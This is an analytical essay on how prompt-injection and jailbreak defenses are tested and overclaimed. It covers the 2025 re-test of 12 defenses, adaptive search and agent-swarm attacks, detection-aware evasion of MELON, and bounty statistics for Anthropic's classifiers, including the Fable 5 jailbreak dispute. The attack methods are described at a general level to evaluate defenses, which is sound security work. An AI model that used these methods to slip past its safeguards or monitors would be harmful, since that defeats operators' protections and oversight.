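By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 defenses they selected, using only known tools and attacks simpler than the developers' own. Many developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without adapting it to theirs. When contacted, 12 of the 13 teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and one didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the original tests couldn't show the techniques' worth, not that the techniques were worthless.

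Developers can detect some signs that an attack is weak before publication, without waiting for someone to find a better one. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who sees only its answers, and that an attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed. If either condition is not met, the attack needs more work. Developers of language-model defenses can likewise check whether they adapted the attack to their defense or ran it with its original settings.

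### The 2025 re-test of 12 defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that language model researchers had forgotten these lessons. They tested 12 published defenses. Three are protective prompts: Spotlighting, RPO and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model to resist attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

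The team used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to a prompt. Reinforcement learning attacks train an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. In the search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote its most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per task. For the human attacks, more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

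For 10 of the 12 defenses, at least one automated attack had a success rate of 90% or more. The rate was 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ and 98% for RPO. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, calendars and similar tools. The search attack raised this to 96%. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, with an attack success rate of 71%. The attack on Data Sentinel made the model perform a different task from the one assigned with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defense.

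The MELON result shows that knowing the defense helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again, since the untrusted text must have prompted them. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about this check and 95% of the time when it did.

Of 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both people and the search attack had tried, the search broke 69% and people collectively broke all of them. But many people tried each combination, and it counted as broken if any of them succeeded, while the search ran only once. The result therefore doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

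Most individual attempts in the contest failed. On one task with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON's developers could truthfully say that it stopped 99.6% of human attacks in that test, and Nasr and colleagues that people broke every defense. These success rates don't measure how hard a defense is to break, because the contest awarded prizes for the shortest working attack, which encouraged people to keep submitting variations of attacks that had already worked. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, although the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

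### What the developers had claimed

Whether these developers overclaimed depends on what they wrote. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) marks or encodes untrusted text so that a model can tell it apart from instructions. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) uses a computer search to find a protective string, called RPO, that a developer adds to each prompt. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it begins to produce harmful text. *StruQ* (2024) introduces a way to train models to obey only a trusted part of the input, and *Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applies a later version of the idea to larger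 models.

| Defense | Claim | Attacks tested | Stated limit or assumption | Success in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Hines and colleagues | Abstract: a "robust defense" that cuts success from over 50% to below 2% | 1,000 documents containing variants of one simple injection | An attacker who knew the system prompt could easily defeat the simplest version | 99% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
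| RPO, Zhou and colleagues | Abstract: can "adapt to worst-case adaptive attacks"; 6% success on GPT-4, 0% on Llama 2 | Attacks from two public benchmarks | The attacker can't change the system prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, Zou and colleagues | Abstract: prevents harmful output "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks" | Nine kinds, some using the model's internals | One of the nine assumes unrealistic access | 100% |
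| *StruQ* | Conclusion: "secure against a wide class" of injections written by people | Static and adaptive injections written by people; computer-optimized attacks | Only improved security against optimized attacks | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign, Chen and colleagues | Abstract: "state-of-the-art robustness against prompt injection attacks" | Seven benchmarks of injections | Covers injections, not jailbreaks | 96% |
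| Data Sentinel, as summarized by Nasr and colleagues | Almost no missed attacks | Adaptive attacks based on simple rules; one optimized attack | The attacker doesn't know a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The charge that developers tried only static attacks fits Spotlighting best. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel did use adaptive or optimized attacks, but those attacks turned out too weak. So the argument usually depends on how strong the attacks were, as it did for the image defenses in 2020.

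Under the coding scheme for abstracts, Spotlighting, RPO and Circuit Breakers contain spin. Hines and colleagues tested three versions of Spotlighting. On GPT-3.5, putting symbols before and after the untrusted text only halved an attack success rate of about 60%. Putting a symbol between all the words lowered the rate to 3.1% when the model summarized documents and 8.0% when it answered questions about them, although GPT-4 and an older model did better. Only encoding the text brought GPT-3.5's rate below 2%, and Hines and colleagues advise against encoding with that model because it badly harms task performance. In the abstract, they credit spotlighting in general with both the low success rate and a "minimal" effect on performance, omitting the weaker results and the harm from encoding.

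Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) later explained that one version of spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an injection, so the model no longer reads them as commands. The paper also warned that the method would probably work poorly in some languages.

Zhou and colleagues included an attacker when they developed RPO. At intervals, their program picks from a set the jailbreak that works best against the current protective string, then adjusts the string to stop it. "Worst-case" therefore means the strongest attack in the set, within a fixed computing budget, but someone who reads only the abstract would expect a much harder test. The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than they describe. They write that RPO is guaranteed to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) on the requests and attacks used to optimize it, but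 their inequality states that the reduction is at least zero, which only guarantees that the rate won't rise.

Zou and colleagues report that on Mistral 7B, one attack still succeeded 23.3% of the time with Circuit Breakers, down from 69.5%, and that three others succeeded more than 10% of the time. The abstract's claim is therefore too broad for that model. On Llama 3 8B, no attack succeeded more than 9.6% of the time.

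The 9.6% was itself too low. It came from an attack that alters the numbers representing the input, which an ordinary user can't do. A month after the paper appeared, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported raising the rate to 100% with a few simple changes to this kind of attack, and said the original robustness claims might be overestimated. This is an example of weak testing. Zou and colleagues reported the rate they measured, and nothing in their paper showed that a better attack would succeed so much more often.

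Meta SecAlign failed almost completely in the re-test, but its abstract contains less spin than Spotlighting's. In the original paper, attacks succeeded less often against it than against models from OpenAI and Google on three of four instruction-following benchmarks, so "state-of-the-art" fairly described those results. However, the abstract leaves out the fact that the benchmarks used fixed attacks, which is a gap.

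The claim for StruQ may still hold after the re-test. Its developers claimed that it was secure against injections written by people but only more resistant to optimized ones, and Nasr and colleagues used an optimized attack. But the attack they print is a plain English message disguised as a system instruction, which a person could easily have written.

### Weaknesses of the re-test

Attackers can overclaim too. In their abstract, Nasr and colleagues report success "above 90% for most" of the defenses, but the success rate depends on the model. They ran the search attack on seven add-on defenses with four models each, and it reached 90% in only 14 of the 28 combinations. With GPT-5 Mini, the rates ranged from 47% to 81%, compared with 75% when no defense was added. The team believes a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this. Under the rule about weaker results, leaving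 these rates out of the abstract is spin, although "for most" indicates that there were exceptions.

Some contrasts between static and adaptive attacks are also exaggerated. Nasr and colleagues write that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, while their own attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from a test in which Spotlighting protected Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to ignore injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even static attacks had made the defense look weak on that model.

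A fairer way to judge a defense is to run the same attack with and without it. The appendix to the re-test has the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Added defense | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries before first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
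| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

This comparison supports the re-test's conclusion. MELON and PIGuard stopped every static attack but reduced the search attack's success rate by only 11% and 29%, respectively, in relative terms. PIGuard's developers could fairly claim some protection against a strong attacker, though the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it.

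Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense and allowed it a lot of computing power. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that a defense can fail because, as Athalye and colleagues observed, an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a developer must rule out all of them. But it also means that the attack success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, as the team warns. The attacker also had information that real attackers may lack, such as a filter's confidence score after each attempt.

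The choice of defenses also matters. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the AI agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. They explain that such systems can handle only some tasks. Because of this selection, their finding that all 12 defenses failed doesn't extend to every kind of defense. Tramèr and colleagues also selected their defenses, but they reported on all the ones they had initially chosen and stated that they hadn't picked them by result.

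Several team members work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build their own safeguards and may benefit when free alternatives look weak. But the results don't obviously favor these companies. Google's Model Armor failed, and the search attack succeeded slightly more often against unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro than against the open Meta SecAlign. The team also checked all successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge probably didn't produce the high success rates.

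### Unskilled attackers and the cost of an attack

The argument against the developers is weakest in its definition of robustness, because many real attackers copy a prompt from the internet and give up if it fails. A filter that stops them prevents harm, even if an expert with 800 queries can get past it. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks and are useful as part of a larger defense.

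Making an attack take more queries also has value. With PIGuard, the median number of queries before a success rose from 13 to 46, not counting the 29% of tasks on which the search never succeeded. An attacker who must email each attempt and can't see how the victim's assistant responds may never manage 46 tries. But an attacker with a copy of the same system can practice in private and send only the version that works, and 46 queries is very few for an automated attack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't study how much computing each break required. They argue that a defense doesn't deserve to be called secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

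AI tools are also reducing the skill a person needs to mount a strong attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker from teams of AI agents that share notes and try to improve on each other's best attempts. Every model they tested was markedly easier to break when the attacker used a more capable model.

These are good reasons to deploy an imperfect filter, but they don't justify calling it robust without qualification. If a developer has evidence that a filter stops copied attacks and triples the number of queries a determined attacker needs, the abstract can claim exactly that.

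No finite series of tests can show that every possible attacker would fail, so one could object that the definition makes every claim of robustness an overclaim. Nasr and colleagues agree that testing has this limit, writing that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". But a serious failed attempt still supports a limited claim, such as "this attack, with 800 tries per task, succeeded on fewer than one task in ten". How much readers should trust the defense beyond that depends on how hard the testers tried to break it.

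### Defenses tested adaptively from the start

Meta SecAlign's developers accepted the result. In a later version of their paper, they write that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and that prompt injection is not solved. Two of them, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, then built a successor with colleagues including Chawin Sitawarin, who had run the search attack in the re-test. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) attribute Meta SecAlign's failure to two features of its training.

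One is that the training penalized the model for moving too far from the behavior of the undefended model on injected text, though that behavior was the problem. SecPO changes the point of comparison. An ideal model would treat an injected document as if the injection weren't there, and would otherwise behave like the undefended model. In symbols,

π_ideal(answer | injected text) = π_undefended(answer | clean text)

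where π is the probability that a model gives a particular answer. Nobody has such an ideal model, but the developers can calculate the right-hand side during training because they have both the undefended model and the clean text.

Meta SecAlign's other flaw was that it was trained only on simple, static injections. For SecPO, an attacking model proposes eight injections per training example and revises them over 30 rounds. The defended model is then trained on the best of the 240. This resembles the training method that had remained effective in image recognition.

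With 800 tries on each of 80 AgentDojo cases, the re-test's search attack succeeded in 81.3% of cases against an undefended 27-billion-parameter model, 78.8% with Meta SecAlign's training and 8.8% with SecPO. The last figure represents seven cases, and its 95% interval is roughly 4% to 17% if the cases are treated as a random sample. On a separate set of simpler tasks, three adaptive attacks succeeded 13.3%, 12.5% and 1.8% of the time against SecPO, compared with at least 90% each against Meta SecAlign. The 1.8% is for the attack in *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which trains a new attacking model against each defense and had found leading defenses still vulnerable. SecPO's scores on nine tests of ordinary performance barely fell or rose.

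In the abstract, Chen and colleagues name the attack, the number of tries and the success rates of both defenses, which is much more than the 2024 abstracts provide. The evidence still has limits. Two of the three attacks on the simpler tasks use the same general approach as the attack used in training, although the methods differ. The AgentDojo figures also include prompt sandwiching, so they don't measure SecPO alone. The main tests assume that attackers can't see the model's internals, but the developers have released it for anyone to download. They argue that attacks using this access produce unreadable text that a simple filter can catch, and report improved resistance to two such attacks.

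Other teams build adaptive attackers into their work. *CoER* (2026) describes training a defender against current and earlier versions of an attacker that learns at the same time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains a model to reason about whether an action serves the user's task before taking it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker for each model it tests, so that no defense benefits from facing an attack designed for a different one.

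Another approach is to check what the model does or writes instead of relying on it to resist attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from nine setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked answers before the user saw them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence, but for a narrow task, since a program can search for a known password but has no equally simple way to recognize dangerous advice.

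Some defenses restrict which actions an AI agent may take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing them against attackers who know the restrictions. It warns that if these defenses collapse as the earlier ones did, "the field is repeating its mistake".

Even an adaptive test can go out of date. According to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By fall 2026, attacks collected in a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers' own agent teams could still reliably make models follow injected instructions. Their test was unusual because each attack aimed for a specific action that was unrelated to the user's task and not necessarily harmful. The researchers also switched off the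 protections that Google places around Gemini, so the result applies to the models and not to Google's finished products.

Kurakin and colleagues also found only one adaptive attacker that other researchers could obtain and rerun, because most teams withhold theirs for fear of misuse. That attacker rarely succeeded even against an earlier generation of models. A developer who used it today could truthfully report a near-zero success rate under adaptive attack, but the result would be almost as uninformative as one from a static list of attacks.

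## Claims that no universal jailbreak was found

When people attack a defense by hand, developers often summarize the result by saying that nobody broke it in thousands of hours. To judge that claim, readers need to know how hard the testers searched, what would have counted as a break, and whether to divide the number of breaks by attempts, people or systems. Anthropic has made several such claims since 2025 and published enough detail to check many of them.

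### The rule of three

A test with no successes doesn't show that the success rate is zero. Suppose *n* people attack a system independently, each with the same chance *p* of breaking it. The chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, a value of *p* is implausible if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest plausible value therefore satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

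The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*.

In Anthropic's first large test, 183 people tried to find a universal jailbreak and none succeeded. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is 3 ÷ 183, or about 1.6% per person. The true rate may be far lower, but at 1.6%, about 16 of every 1,000 similar attackers on a public service would succeed on average. The same calculation for the 3,000 hours of testing gives an upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, which is a week's work for 25 people.

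These limits apply to later attackers only if those attackers resemble the testers. A criminal group might be less skilled than experienced red teamers, or it might have better tools and far more to gain. Calculating a limit per hour also means treating every hour as equally productive, although attackers learn as they go.

### 183 people and ten questions

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the filters. According to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, 183 of them actively took part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

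The figure of "over 3,000" hours is cautious. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) from usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports. That is about 26 hours for each of the 183 active participants. In a later test of similar filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successful attackers needed an average of 27 hours to find a method that got every question answered. Many of the 183 may therefore have stopped too early, which the group total can't show.

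The definition of a break is less clear than the number of hours. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that reliably gets detailed answers to the "vast majority" of questions in a domain. Their abstract says "most" of the questions, while in the announcement it had to work on all ten. Apart from one disputed case, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's. Nobody got more than six answers at a similar level of detail to an unrestricted model's. Six out of ten is ordinarily "most", so if anyone reached six with one method, the abstract's wording is too strong, though the announcement's claim isn't affected.

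In the disputed case, a participant's report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because they traced it to a flaw in the surrounding software, which let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the filters, but an attacker doesn't care which part of a system fails. Counting it as a successful attack on the whole system would make the observed rate 1 in 183 and raise the 95% upper limit from 1.6% to about 3%.

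The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic says this in the first paragraph of the announcement, but the paper's abstract omits it. The abstract gives the result of the 3,000 hours and then a 0.38% increase in refusals, but that figure comes from a later version that had been through only automated tests. Under the coding scheme for abstracts, omitting the prototype's over-refusal is spin, because readers will assume that one system achieved both results.

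### Four winners in the public demo

The public demo of February 2025 had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Four winners got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic ruled one of their methods universal and another borderline, and decided that the other two didn't meet the contest's criteria.

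| Unit | Total | All eight questions answered | Method ruled universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | over 300,000 | about 1 in 75,000 | about 1 in 300,000 |
| Hours | about 3,700 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Participants | 339 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Systems | 1 | broken | broken |

Every row is correct. An operator could use the rate per interaction to estimate how much hostile traffic to expect before a jailbreak succeeds. The rate per participant helps predict how many newcomers will succeed if each has to start from nothing. But someone who has a universal jailbreak can reuse it or pass it on, and the earlier 300,000 interactions then can't be used to predict the result of the next one. The last row matters most to a developer deciding whether the system can keep dangerous information from the public.

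The number of participants is uncertain. Anthropic reported 339, but its chart shows the same number of people passing the first question, so the total apparently leaves out everyone who failed it. The universal jailbreak came from a team of two, which Anthropic counted as one participant.

The automated grader that checked whether answers were detailed enough could also have affected the count. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of all gradings would have come out differently on a second run. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, and the number of winners remained four.

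The demo doesn't contradict the earlier test. If each of the 183 people had the demo's 1-in-339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there would still be a 58% chance that none of them found one. The comparison is rough because the systems and questions differed, but it shows that a test in which 183 people find no universal jailbreak can rule out very little.

Anthropic's pages can seem contradictory about the result. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote of a bug bounty on the first-generation filters "in which one universal jailbreak was found". The 2025 announcement calls the test with 183 people a "bug-bounty program", and those people found no universal jailbreak. The January sentence most likely refers to the demo, which offered cash prizes from its third day and produced one method that Anthropic called universal. If so, both pages are correct, but someone who read only the January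 page would not learn that the filters were tested twice, with different results.

### One finding in 198,000 attempts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports further red teaming of the older design, along with three newer ones. Its main measure is the *high-risk vulnerability*, an attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

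| System | Queries | High-risk findings | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, at half the detail |
| Filter that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, at half the detail |
| Two-stage design | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None at a "similar" level of detail |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None "comparable in detail" |

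Testers found no universal jailbreaks of the older design in the first test, one in the demo and four here. The tests used different versions, models and questions, so all three counts can be right. A report could cite any of them as the result for the older design.

The final system has the lowest rate, as Anthropic says, but one finding is too few to establish how much stronger it is. If it were no stronger than the previous generation, chance alone would produce a split at least this favorable about 15% of the time. If it were no stronger than the two-stage design, chance would do so about 50% of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weak evidence. At the previous generation's rate of 4 in 695,000, a test of 198,000 queries would find none about a third of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, but many came from the same people pursuing the same idea,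 so the real uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest.

The table's last column applies different standards to different systems. For the first two, the paper counts attacks that reached half the detail of an unguarded model, but for the last two it refers to similar or comparable detail. If those words mean more than half, the newer systems had an easier test to pass. The one high-risk attack on the final system drew answers to at least six of the eight questions at half the detail, and it is unclear from the abstract whether it drew answers to all eight at that level. A footnote in the same paper describes universal jailbreaks as methods that work on "a majority of target queries", so this attack would arguably count as universal.

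The two-stage design is the clearest example of how a bounty program can miss universal jailbreaks. After 569,000 queries, no one in the program had found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions in full detail. But according to another footnote, expert red teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that specialist testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, although the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also found a way past the safeguards of every system in its December 2025 report, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Reporting the time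 to the first break has an advantage over reporting that no universal jailbreak was found, because the times can be compared between systems, at least when similar people do the testing.

### The launch claims for Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with filters meant to block help with cyberattacks and some other dangerous work. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), states that an outside bug bounty produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". It adds that AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial test and that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible.

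The document behind the post, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, describes the bounty in more detail. In the bounty's public part, people made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took "on the order of 1,000 hours". But they were attacking Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, behind safeguards similar to Fable's. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Only the private part used Fable itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

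By the rule of three, the true success rate in the private part could be as high as 0.15% per submission, or about one in 670. The limit for universal jailbreaks in the public part is 50 times lower, but it applies to Fable only if the two sets of safeguards are equally strong. Both used the same filter, but the *probe*, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, was trained separately for each model. Anthropic says its confidence is limited because the systems are not identical, and because participants had no access suited to heavy automation and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

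The launch post omits the substitute model and these limits, and it changes "on the order of" 1,000 hours to "over" 1,000. Under the coding scheme, leaving out the test conditions is a gap. It would be spin if attacking Opus 4.8 were clearly a harder or easier test than attacking Fable, but the system card gives no evidence either way.

AISI's red teamers made more progress than the bounty's participants. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model to complete several steps of a longer attack, but it didn't reliably get the model to complete a whole one. AISI warned that these results were interim and that the time they took doesn't measure how Fable compares with other models.

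The security firm Trajectory Labs found a method that got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version. It also jailbroke the model on several simpler tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. Two other firms failed to complete any of the tasks they tried. Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, found that Fable complied with no harmful single requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks were static attacks, so this result is weak evidence of how Fable would fare against attackers who adapt to its filters.

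Anthropic wrote in the system card that it expected its filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is a better claim than "no universal jailbreak found" because it specifies the attackers' skill level and the length of the attack, and a later test could prove it wrong.

### The order of June 12

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The government and Anthropic agreed that Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard, but disagreed about how much it mattered.

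*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies. The jailbreaks apparently gave the researchers information useful for cyberattacks. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the order followed when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access to the model.

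The administration also objected to the company's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. Willison quotes a news report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested the solution might simply be an "attitude fix".

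None of these statements gave the public evidence of how serious the jailbreak was. Calling the source credible is a reason to investigate a report, but it doesn't show what the model produced. According to Anthropic, the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern either. The complaint about conduct is separate, and even proof that the jailbreak was trivial wouldn't have answered it.

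Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", although the company had also reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It said the demonstration had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known.

Anthropic also said that testers had worked on Fable's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" and that none had found a universal jailbreak. It left out AISI's progress, which it had disclosed three days earlier. The omission counts as spin under the coding scheme because the launch post and system card both include this less favorable fact. The system card lists roughly 1,000 hours in the bounty and a few weeks of work by outside testers, but no hours for Anthropic's own red teaming, so readers couldn't check the larger total. Quartz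 (2026) repeated the claim as thousands of hours of red teaming "the models", although most of the bounty's attempts had been on Opus 4.8.

Another sentence in the reply went further, saying the tests had shown Fable's safeguards to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". The public evidence supports this only for Anthropic's own models. In an internal test, an automated attacker completed 5% of tasks with Fable, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. The unnamed partner ranked Fable first among the models it had tried, but the only ones the system card names are Anthropic's. AISI had said that its results were not a measure of relative robustness. The sentence therefore overclaims, at least on the evidence readers could see.

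### Whether the bypass exposed a new capability

Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30, in its post on redeploying the model. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The June 12 statement hadn't mentioned this code. When Anthropic then tested other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

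Anthropic's argument runs as follows:

1. A jailbreak is dangerous to the extent that it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.
2. Weaker models reproduced everything in the Amazon report.
3. The jailbreak therefore exposed no capability unique to Fable.

The first premise is sensible for judging harm, but not for judging whether a safeguard worked. The second is a factual claim that outsiders couldn't check, because Anthropic named the models but published no transcripts, vulnerabilities or attempt counts. It had good reason to withhold some of this, since details could have helped attackers.

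The conclusion is sound for the results in the report, but it doesn't show what else the technique could have done. Strong and weak models can both find easy flaws, so finding them doesn't tell the two apart. A better test would use the same technique on vulnerabilities that only the strongest models can find, but Anthropic's post doesn't describe one. Critics who called the jailbreak dangerous would have needed an example of the technique producing something that weaker models could not, and the government didn't publish any.

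Anthropic also described the behavior as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" of a kind that its filters block only as a precaution. That description fits finding known flaws better than writing exploit code. In a post about its cyber safeguards, published after the model's return, Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk uses it expects Fable to block. The company could reply that a demonstration any small model can write is hardly an exploit, but readers would need to see the code to decide.

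Anthropic also disputed Pliny the Liberator's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company examined the examples and concluded that some outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only public information. Franco (2026) counted individual harmful answers instead of universal methods and concluded that the best-tested models, including Fable 5, remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack.

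### The return and the 99% figure

Fable 5 came back on July 1 with the new classifier. Anthropic stated that the classifier blocks "the specific technique" from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The post doesn't give the number of tests. By the rule of three, a team would need about 300 tests with no failures to support a block rate above 99% with 95% confidence, and more if some attempts got through.

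The wording is careful, because the figure covers only one technique. It doesn't show how the classifier handles modified versions, which attackers will presumably try once the original stops working. The figure is useful evidence of a repair, but it would be no better than a result on a fixed list with one entry as evidence that Fable had become harder to jailbreak in general.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This could be the best evidence in the dispute because it comes from government experts. But the post gives only Anthropic's summary of their view, without attack success rates or the number of hours spent testing.

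According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic fixed the reported problem and also offered the government more early access to its models. Either change could have satisfied officials, so the lifting of the order doesn't show which side was right about the jailbreak.

### Whether "universal" is a fair threshold

The case for counting only universal jailbreaks assumes that people need sustained help to cause mass harm. In a report on its safeguards against weapons misuse, Anthropic argued that someone using a model to build a weapon capable of mass harm would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Sharma and colleagues add that a novice can't check the answers, so they must be reliable as well as detailed. One lucky answer helps such a person very little, while a method that works on nearly every question gives them the equivalent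 of an expert adviser. On this view, a count of all jailbreaks would mix trivial failures with dangerous ones.

Even for weapons, this reasoning has a weakness, because an attacker could use a different jailbreak for each question. In the 2025 demo, two of the four winners got all eight answers with methods that Anthropic didn't consider universal. The contest guidelines may have justified that ruling, but the two had obtained the same forbidden information as the official winner. All four successes should count when judging whether a determined person can get everything they need.

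The reasoning is even weaker for hacking, where a single working exploit for widely used software can do great damage. Anthropic has since accepted this point. In its proposed scale for jailbreak severity, universality is one of four factors, and a narrow technique can receive a higher rating if it produces one very dangerous result.

Definitions of "universal" also vary from one document to the next:

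| Source | What makes a jailbreak universal |
|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, main text | Works reliably on the vast majority of questions in a domain |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Gets detailed answers to all ten questions |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, footnote | Works consistently on a majority of questions in a domain |
| Anthropic, launch post, June 9 | Lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards |
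| Anthropic, system card, June 9 | Unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once |
| Anthropic, statement, June 12 | Bypasses safeguards very broadly and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities |
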